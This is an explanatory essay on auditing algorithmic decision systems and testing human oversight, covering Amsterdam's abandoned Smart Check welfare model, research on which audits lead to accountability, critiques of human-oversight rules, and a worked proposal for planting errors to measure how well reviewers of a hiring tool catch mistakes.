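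Lighthouse Reports has a plausible explanation for the extra investigations, which is that the city probably set the threshold for flagging someone too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but nobody has explained why the bias reversed. Chance may have contributed to the reversal, because a sample of 1,600 applications contains fairly few wrongly flagged people in each group.

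In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. Staff had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Does stopping a system count as success?

Amsterdam's decision was a success in one important sense, because the pilot found a fault that most of the people who approved the project had not discovered, and the city acted on it before the model came into routine use. The city could easily have relied on the earlier results. In *Researchworthiness*, its public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, it wrote that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose cases better than a member of staff. The entry still contained these claims after an update in September 2025, although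 it listed the model as out of use.

Stopping the model may have done little to reduce bias against applicants, because the city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. According to the joint investigation, the city promised to study its caseworkers' biases but repeatedly postponed the report. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision".

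The number of investigations is a better reason to think that stopping helped. Suppose caseworkers send 70 of 1,000 applications for investigation and half turn out to be fine. If the model sends 100 and is right just as often, 50 people face a pointless investigation instead of 35. The city did not publish such a simple comparison, and the sources disagree about whether caseworkers also screened the pilot applications. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced them, while the joint investigation describes a person also reviewing each application. Without that second review, the city couldn't compare the biases of the model and its caseworkers over the same period.

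A full audit should also have examined whether the city needed the model. The Participation Council had raised this question more than a year before the pilot, and acting on its advice would have saved money and spared some applicants from taking part in an experiment. However, the city would not have learned how the model performed, and a more confident official might have revived the idea later.

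Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam's first test is a partial exception, since it revealed bias without affecting any applicant. But a bias in the opposite direction appeared only in live use, so testing before launch can't replace checks afterwards.

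Withdrawing a system is a clearer success when its replacement can't have the same fault. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Twitter used AI to crop pictures in users' timelines. Independent researchers and Twitter's own staff found that the AI was more likely to focus on white faces, and the company removed the problem by replacing most of the cropped previews with full images. A welfare office that withdraws a system still has to choose whom to investigate, unless it investigates everyone or no one.

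### Which audits lead to action

These cases are famous partly because the auditee responded. For *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022 and examined examples from journalism, campaign groups, government, law firms and consultancies. They conclude that only some audits lead to the accountability the auditors want, such as a redesigned product, a new policy or a ban.

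Academic audits often had no clear effect. Many researchers measured a problem without asking anyone to do anything about it. In papers that audited a product, model or algorithm, about a third of the abstracts mentioned bias, but only 14% mentioned accountability. *Can AI be Accountable?* concludes from this that auditors need to state the problem and their goal as well as their method.

Journalists had the most impact in the review. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup helped bring about a settlement that required Facebook to stop using one of its tools for targeting housing adverts. They also helped bring about the abolition of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners and lawyers forced changes too. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained a court order against cuts that an algorithm had made to assistance for people with developmental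 disabilities.

The effects of audits by paid consultancies were mostly unclear. After ORCAA's audit, HireVue said it would stop using facial analysis in its hiring assessments, but a campaign group had already complained to the Federal Trade Commission, and the complaint may have influenced the decision more than the audit did.

Birhane and colleagues found that an audit's target, goals and communication mattered more than whether the auditor worked inside the company or the audit took place before launch. Specific audits tended to have more effect. *Gender Shades* named three companies and a fault they could fix, whereas each company could have assumed that a general warning about biased software applied to someone else. But a narrow target also makes it easier for a company to improve only what the audit measures, as the later face-analysis tests suggest. Internal auditors have earlier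 access to a system, but they may face retaliation or fail to persuade their managers.

The review helps explain how audits can work, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do. Birhane and colleagues do not calculate a success rate. They also searched academic conferences broadly, but for journalism they examined two of the most prominent outlets. Comparing typical academic papers with celebrated investigations will make journalism look more effective than it is.

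They also counted many kinds of impact, including news coverage and fines. The UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The fine is a serious penalty and gives the company a reason to change, but someone would have to examine what TikTok did with children's data afterward to find out whether children are safer.

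## Testing the reviewer and the system together

The audits of face analysis and of the health-care score measured what the software produced. An audit of the hiring tool can likewise show that it recommends 70% of suitable men and 42% of suitable women. But recruiters read those recommendations before anyone gets an interview, and they may narrow the gap, widen it or leave it unchanged. Rules on human oversight leave the recruiters' effect unmeasured. An employer can appoint a trained reviewer with full authority to override the tool, as the AI Act will require, and never find out whether that person catches mistakes. To learn how its process treats applicants, the employer has to test the tool and the reviewer together and judge them by the decisions applicants receive.

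### Green's case against trusting oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 policy documents on the subject, including laws, official guidance and two court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions that rest "solely" on automation, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

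Organizations can easily avoid restrictions on "solely" automated decisions, such as the GDPR's, by adding a nominal human check. These restrictions also don't cover many of the most controversial systems, because an official usually makes the final decision in courts and welfare agencies anyway. Officials' discretion helps only if they use it well. Green cites a study of live face recognition in London, in which police judged the computer's matches correct about three times as often as they actually were.

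None of the documents that call for "meaningful" involvement defines it precisely. They generally say reviewers should have the authority to disagree, should understand the system and should weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that many officials already have this authority, that explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and that telling people to check a machine's work does not eliminate automation bias.

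Green concludes that the vast majority of evidence suggests people can't do what human oversight policies expect of them. That conclusion now looks too broad. Radiologists using AI found more cancers in the MASAI trial, and Allegheny's call workers, whom Green mentions as an exception, noticed many faulty scores. But results vary so much between settings that an agency can't assume its own reviewers will succeed.

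Green also argues that oversight policies make faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. The court upheld the sentence before it because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless unless it can change sentences, and that if it does change them, the court's worries about errors and due process return.

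Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After a faulty face match led police in Detroit to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Green holds the chief and the software companies more responsible than the detectives, because the chief and the companies chose to introduce a poorly tested system. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

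In both cases, officials cited human oversight to defend a system. Green does not show that they would have rejected the system without that defence, which would be much harder to prove.

### What an agency would have to prove

Green proposes that before anyone uses a high-stakes system, an agency must justify it in writing and the public or an accountable body must approve it. Green does not propose removing the reviewers.

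The agency would begin by asking whether the system is acceptable at all. Green thinks governments should ban some uses, such as police face recognition, however accurate they are, because a reviewer who caught every false match would not make the surveillance just. For other systems, the answer depends on how far the agency can trust the algorithm and how much the decision needs individual judgement:

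| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Green wrote about governments, but an employer could use the same scheme. Choosing whom to interview takes a fair amount of individual judgement, and the hiring tool misses 58% of suitable women. Under Green's scheme, people would probably make the choice until the provider had improved the tool.

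If a system might help, its developers would test how people use it. They would start with members of the public, whom they can recruit quickly online, to find out where people and the system work poorly together. They and the agency would then repeat the test with practitioners. The agency would adopt the system only if the results suggested that it improved human decisions and that people could do the checking expected of them. After adopting it, the agency would keep monitoring its use, for example by comparing overrides by race.

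Green's local model for public approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts. Since 2018, city departments there have had to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want and get the city council's approval. State and federal agencies could invite public comments, as they already do on new regulations. Such a process might have stopped Robodebt, because the department would have had to defend income averaging in public after government lawyers had doubted that it was legal. The body Green proposes could also have blocked Smart Check in Amsterdam, where the Participation Council could only advise the city against it.

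### Cost, delay and flawed officials

Testing costs money, and a small agency may have neither researchers nor enough staff to take part. Green would limit the requirement to high-stakes decisions. Agencies that buy the same product could also share results, although Green notes that staff reactions to a tool depend on how an office introduces it.

Cheap tests on the public can also mislead. In the Dutch experiments, members of the public showed selective adherence but civil servants did not, so an agency that had tested only the public would have prepared for the wrong problem. Still, Amsterdam spent about €535,000 on Smart Check before abandoning it, far less than the A$475 million of the Australian government's latest Robodebt settlement alone.

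Delay is a more serious objection. In Grimon and Mills's trial, a risk score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries, so each month spent approving such a tool would leave some children unprotected. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms, but that is little help to a child whom the score would have protected. A better answer is to start a live trial as soon as the laboratory tests look good, using the tool in a random half of cases, so that some people benefit while the agency gathers evidence.

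Unaided officials are also flawed, and they don't have to pass a test. Amsterdam found that its caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Green uses human decisions as the benchmark, so a proper comparison should expose the officials' faults. But if the evidence is unclear, Green would keep the human process, however poor it is. This caution makes sense for a system that can repeat one mistake 20,000 times a week, as Robodebt did, but it is harder to defend where good evidence shows that officials already discriminate.

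### Safeguards that expect reviewers to fail

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the assumption that reviewers and auditors will sometimes be incompetent or badly motivated. Democracies guard against bad officials with elections, courts and separate powers, and Laux proposes six similar principles for overseeing AI. They are meant mainly for public bodies, but for the hiring tool they might look like this:

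| Principle | What it could mean for the hiring tool | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The employer shows that its reviewers can do the job | People disagree about what a fair result is |
| Periodical mandates | The employer changes its outside auditor every few years | A new auditor knows less about the tool |
| Collective decisions | Three people decide disputed cases | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
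| Limited powers | Several equally skilled auditors compete and check one another | Such skills are scarce |
| Accountability | Applicants can appeal, and negligent reviewers can be liable | Applicants need to know how the review worked |
| Transparency | The employer publishes its reviewers' test results | Ordinary readers must be able to understand them |

Laux sees much merit in Green's demand for evidence but warns against false certainty. Almost everyone agrees that a safety check should prevent deaths, but a reviewer's score for "fairness" depends on whose definition the tester used.

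The principle of collective decisions also shows a weakness in the AI Act's rule that two people must verify a face match. Laux argues that two are too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgements, and would add a third. The blood-cell experiment showed that even three may not help when errors are rare.

Laux wants the technical standards under the AI Act to make organisations disclose how well their overseers perform. Research suggests that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a person is involved. Without published results on the overseers' performance, people can't tell whether that trust is justified. Laux did not test whether the six principles improve oversight.

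### A test for the hiring tool

The employer could start with a seeded-error test, slipping outputs known to be wrong into the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. The planted cases should be fictitious applicants, so that no real applicant loses out on a job when a reviewer misses an error. They should also be rare, because people miss more errors when errors are rare, and a test in which half the recommendations were wrong would overstate how well reviewers catch errors in their ordinary work.

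Reviewers should believe that errors planted in a test come from the tool. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers could correct an unfairly harsh grade. They were less likely to do so when they thought an AI had given the grade than when they thought a person had. A test whose planted errors appear to come from a colleague could therefore overstate how well reviewers check the tool.

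Many of the planted errors should be wrongful rejections. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office describes a manager whose automated recruitment tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager looks closely at the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. A test that planted only unsuitable applicants among the green candidates could give this manager an excellent score. The employer should also include recommendations known to be correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly change them.

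Seeded errors cover only the mistakes that the tester thought of. To find others, a second reviewer should read a random sample of real applications without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the two reviewers disagree, either may be wrong, so a third person should decide. The employer should not present the second review as an extra safety check, because the first reviewer might then leave problems for the second to find.

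The employer also needs to compare the reviewed tool with the tool alone and with people alone. It could use the 1,000 past applications that recruiters judged blind in the earlier audit example, 250 of which came from suitable applicants. New reviewers, whom the employer assigns at random, would decide on them with or without the tool. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the last two rows:

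| Who decides | Suitable men chosen | Suitable women chosen | Unsuitable applicants chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 105 of 150 (70%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 21 |
| People alone | 99 of 150 (66%) | 64 of 100 (64%) | 60 |
| People with the tool | 111 of 150 (74%) | 52 of 100 (52%) | 30 |

An audit of the software would produce only the first row. The reviewers improve on the tool by finding ten more suitable women and six more suitable men. Compared with people alone, the combination finds the same number of suitable applicants (163) and halves the number of wasted interviews, but it finds 12 fewer suitable women and 12 more suitable men. Neither an audit of the tool nor a rule requiring a reviewer would reveal this difference.

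### Why override rates prove little

Override rates are easy to collect but can mislead. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each overrides 50, a rate of 5%. The first corrects 40 errors but also overrides 10 correct recommendations, which leaves 20 errors. The second corrects only five errors and overrides 45 correct recommendations, which leaves 90. A rate of zero would be ideal if the tool made no mistakes, but if it made many, it would mean the reviewer had corrected none of them.

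Some regulators have treated a reviewer's frequent agreement with the system as a sign that a decision is really automated. Green objects that if a system needs many overrides to be acceptable, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Such guidance may also encourage reviewers to override the system for show.

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. This is a much better rule than flagging reviewers for routine agreement alone. A good score on a seeded-error test would be one way for reviewers to show genuine assessment.

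Comparing override rates between groups requires the same care. The hiring tool wrongly rejects 58 of the 352 women it turns down (16%) and 45 of the 480 men (9%). A perfect reviewer would therefore overturn women's rejections at almost twice the rate of men's. An employer that saw only the override rates might accuse that reviewer of favouring women.

Finally, the employer should track what happens to applicants. It can't learn about the people it rejected from the performance of those it hired, so it could also interview a few randomly chosen rejected applicants, without telling the interviewers which ones they are. In the last row of the table, people using the tool reject 807 applicants, 87 of whom are suitable. Forty random interviews would find about four of them. That is too few for a precise estimate, but the interviews would reveal a process that was rejecting many good candidates.

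### How many errors to plant

Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors. The best estimate of their detection rate is 60%. If p is the share they caught and n the number of errors, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, which covers both a poor reviewer and a fairly good one. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors:

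| Errors planted | Margin if reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30 points |
| 25 | 19 points |
| 50 | 14 points |
| 200 | 7 points |
| 800 | 3 points |

Results for subgroups are even less reliable. If half of the 50 errors concern women and half concern men, the reviewers might catch 18 of the 25 errors about women (72%) and 12 of the 25 about men (48%). The margin of error on this 24-point difference is about 26 points, so the difference could be due to chance. An employer that wanted to know about older women might have only ten errors to judge from.

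The formula also assumes that each error is an independent test. If five reviewers see ten errors each and one is not paying attention, that person could account for half of the 20 misses. The average is then a poor estimate of how often the other four miss errors, or how often future reviewers will.

A reviewer's value depends on how many correct recommendations they spoil as well as how many errors they catch. The reviewer in the earlier example also caught 30 of 50 errors, but spoiled so many correct recommendations that the employer ended up with eight more errors than it would have had without review. The margin of error on that figure is about 14, so even with 1,000 known answers, the employer could not be sure whether this reviewer did more good than harm.

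Someone therefore has to decide who has the burden of proof. The legal presumption that Cen and Alur propose for software audits can apply to reviewers too. If the employer has to prove that its reviewers catch at least half of all errors, catching 30 of 50 seeded errors is not enough, because the true rate could be 46%. If a regulator has to prove that they catch fewer than half, the employer easily passes with the same result. Green would put the burden on whoever relies on the oversight. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors would then have to be tested on about 200 seeded errors to have an 80% chance of passing.

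This adds little to the reviewing workload. At three minutes per file, reading 200 planted applications takes ten hours, which the employer can spread over several months of normal work. Writing convincing applications would take longer than reading them. The employer would also have to repeat the test after a major change to the tool, since old results may no longer apply.

### Who runs such tests

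Researchers have asked for the law to require such tests. While the AI Act was still a proposal, one of them recommended in The Parliament Magazine that lawmakers acknowledge that human oversight may not always work, and that they require randomised controlled trials of it as part of the assessment of high-risk systems. The researcher also recommended that if oversight can't prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in that form. In the researcher's own experiment, people had not learned to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

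The final Act requires effective oversight but does not prescribe such trials. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the requirement is meaningless unless someone assesses whether the measures against automation bias work. They expect that re-enacting a reviewer's decisions for a court case would usually be too expensive, but suggest that standardised tests could eventually make such assessments cheaper. An employer that had tested its reviewers all along would already have some of the evidence.

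*Human review*, from the UK's ICO, tells organisations to write a test plan with a sample size, a target accuracy rate and an acceptable tolerance, and to log each override with its reasons. It also suggests "mystery shopping" as an option, in which reviewers who disagree with the AI receive deliberately misleading information. This would test whether reviewers stand by an objection, but not whether they notice an error. The guidance reports no results from either kind of test.

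American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* includes a suggestion that companies periodically inject errors into AI outputs and track whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is the clearest example of a company doing this and publishing the result. It had more than 1,000 testers, so the margin of error on its detection rate is only about two percentage points, but it was a single experiment with paid participants. No hospital or employer appears to have published results from routinely planting errors in the AI output that its own staff review.

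The closest established practice is in airport security. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) adds fake images of guns and explosives to X-rays of real luggage and records whether screeners spot them. Screeners search images rather than check an AI system's verdicts, but like people who review AI outputs, they have to find rare problems among many harmless cases.

Poor data collection limited what the TSA could learn from such a programme. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016), which audits US federal agencies, found that software problems and a lack of automatic uploading had kept individual airports from sending their results to the national database. As a result, nobody could get a complete picture of how screeners across the country were doing.

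Undercover inspectors also try to carry prohibited items through airport checkpoints. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported that screeners, their equipment or their procedures had failed more than half the time, according to a source familiar with the classified findings. When they asked whether the figure was 80%, the source said they were "in the ballpark". Such a test examines the whole process, as a test of the hiring tool should, but managers cannot tell from a single failure rate whether to retrain the screeners or replace the machines. The tests also need checking. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, GAO considered the results of the TSA's covert testing to be of questionable value.

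Finding a weakness did not ensure that anyone fixed it, either. GAO (2019) reported that TSA inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities found in covert tests to a formal process for fixing them since 2015, and that the process had resolved none by September 2018. In some cases, officials took up to seven months to decide which office should start work, and the TSA had set no deadlines. An employer that tests its reviewers should decide beforehand which result would make it change or withdraw the tool, who would do so and how soon.
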